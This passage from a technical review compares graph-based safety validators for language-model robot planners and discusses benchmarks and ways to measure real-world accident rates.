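| Qi and colleagues | answered the planner's queries about its own plan | safety | 4 violations, compared with 8 to 14 | two real robots | no test that removed only the graph |
| Das and colleagues, GARV | listed the routes behind each action | safety | caught 12 of 12 hidden violations, and 2 more in 14 plans by a language model | written cases and graphs | the team planted the hazards |
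| Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard | described the scene to the model that wrote the rules | safety | unsafe plans under attack fell from 92.3% to 2.3% | simulation, plus a real wheeled robot | few safe requests, none of them difficult |
| Taheri and colleagues, RuleGraph | supplied the scene for rules and simulated plans | safety and task success | attack success fell from 100% to 0%; 83.5% of requests handled correctly | symbolic simulation | the team wrote the requests to suit its method |
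| Obi and colleagues, SafeGate | scene relations informed the hazard analysis | safety | no unsafe commands authorized; 92.8% of safe ones authorized | written commands | tests the request, before any plan exists |
| Althobaiti and colleagues | supplied flight rules as text | safety | unsafe code caught rose from 4 to 16 of 40 | code for a simulated drone | no facts about the scene |
| Petruzzellis and colleagues, HVR | informed the planner and the validator | task success | correctness rose from 49.0% to 94.2% | simulated kitchen | no hazards |
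| Ekpo and colleagues, VeriGraph | tested each move of an object | task success | success at stacking rose from 0.35 to 0.65 | scenes with 3 to 7 objects | the checked version also planned in shorter stages |
| Wang and colleagues, GAVEL | tested and repaired each action | task success | completed tasks rose from 21.8% to 88.8% | symbolic simulation | didn't count dangerous plans |

The three studies of task success measure only whether plans work, so their gains, which include some of the largest, are not safety results.

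Among the safety studies, only GARV and the drone study isolate the graph's effect. Both results favour the graph, but GARV's rests mostly on planted hazards and the drone study's on 80 pieces of code.

The percentages can't be ranked across papers, and a gap of a few points between two papers means very little. RoboGuard let through 2.3% of attacks in its own team's test, but 5.7% when Taheri and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, and 10% when they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Some of this variation is noise, since 5.7% is only four attacks out of 70, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The rest comes from differences in the model, the attacks and what counts as a failure.

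### What current benchmarks can test

Most benchmarks for robots with language models test the planner, but they can also test a validator. Having the planner write its plans once, saving them, and giving the same plans to each validator takes the least compute, because the comparison needs no further calls to the planner. It also tests every validator on the same errors.

In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues present SAFEL, a 2025 framework that tests two abilities separately. Its command refusal test measures whether a model rejects unsafe commands, and its plan safety test measures whether the model writes plans that are safe and can run. They argue that earlier evaluations often relied on coarse success rates, which make it hard to tell where and why a model failed, so they divide the plan test into modules, including goal interpretation and the modelling of state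 changes.

Those modules correspond to parts of a validator. A plan for warm water might pass because the extracted goal left out "warm", which is a fault in goal interpretation. It might also pass because the validator still has the microwave recorded as open, which is a fault in the state changes. Under a single safety score, both would count as the same failure, although they need different repairs.

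Other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 suit different parts of the check:

| Part of the check | Benchmark | How it helps | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names to objects | *HEAL* | includes invented objects and synonyms, so the validator must reject the first and accept the second | a mismatch isn't necessarily a danger |
| Preconditions and effects | *SIMMER* | follows the state through long cooking plans | many of its errors spoil a meal without hurting anyone |
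| Safety rules | *CAPSafe* | places about a dozen hazards in each scene | complete descriptions make the graph unrealistically good |
| Facts that change the verdict | *SayDo* | combines harmless requests with hazardous contents | only eleven tasks |
| Refusing or questioning a request | SafeGate's 230 commands | covers manipulation, navigation and assistance at three levels of complexity, with expert labels | no plan to compare with a graph |

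The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues counts dangerous actions, which gives every plan a precise label. It also makes it easy to cheat by accident. If a developer copies the benchmark's danger conditions into the validator, the validator will catch nearly every dangerous action, but the score will show only that the copying worked. Someone who hasn't seen the danger conditions should write the validator's rules.

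If the judge is a language model, its agreement with people is worth testing separately. ASIMOV, a benchmark that Taheri and colleagues describe, includes human labels for which instructions are undesirable. A graph doesn't help with that test, because the test concerns the instruction and people's opinion of it.

The largest gap in these benchmarks is that the graph is unrealistically accurate. If a program builds the graph from a complete description of the scene, the validator starts with perfect facts, which no camera will supply. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by keeping the true state in the simulator and giving the validator a damaged copy. They might delete 2% of the facts, then 5%, then 10%, and measure the false acceptances each time.

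Evaluators should test missing hazards separately from other missing facts, because missing hazards cause most of the false acceptances. If the camera misses 10% of hazards, a rule that looks for recorded hazards can catch at most 90% of the plans that are unsafe because of them, however good the rest of the validator is. A rule that requires confirmation that the cup is empty could catch more, but it would also reject more plans. A test with damaged graphs would measure both effects, and a household would want those results before choosing a setting.

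### Counting accidents outside the laboratory

The results in the comparison of studies come from tests that the developers ran themselves, in simulators, on written cases or in short trials with a robot. They don't include accident counts from robots working in people's homes, which would measure the reduction in unsafe actions most directly but are hard to collect.

Serious accidents should be rare, so measuring their rate takes many errands. A robot that runs 20 errands a day completes 7,300 in a year. A year without an accident would be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 2,400 errands. Ten such robots would lower that limit to about one in 24,000, if their homes were different enough to count as independent evidence.

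Researchers can measure the check's effect by logging every plan the planner writes, including the rejected ones, along with what the cameras recorded, and then replaying the plans in a simulator with and without the check. This is safer than switching off the check in half the homes to get a comparison, which nobody should do. The simulation will lack anything the cameras missed, so people still need to inspect some of the real rooms.

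They also need to review accepted plans, because a false acceptance that happens to cause no harm would otherwise go unnoticed. In the example of 1,000 plans, 10 of the 865 accepted plans are unsafe. A random review of 100 accepted plans would miss all ten about 29% of the time. Reviewing plans that use heat, blades or chemicals first is much more efficient. If all ten were among 200 such plans, a random review of 100 of those would almost certainly find at least one.

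False rejections are easier to find, since the person who wanted the warm water will probably complain. A developer who relies on complaints will hear about nearly every false rejection, but about almost none of the unsafe plans that passed the check and happened to cause no harm. The developer will therefore be under steady pressure to make the validator more lenient.
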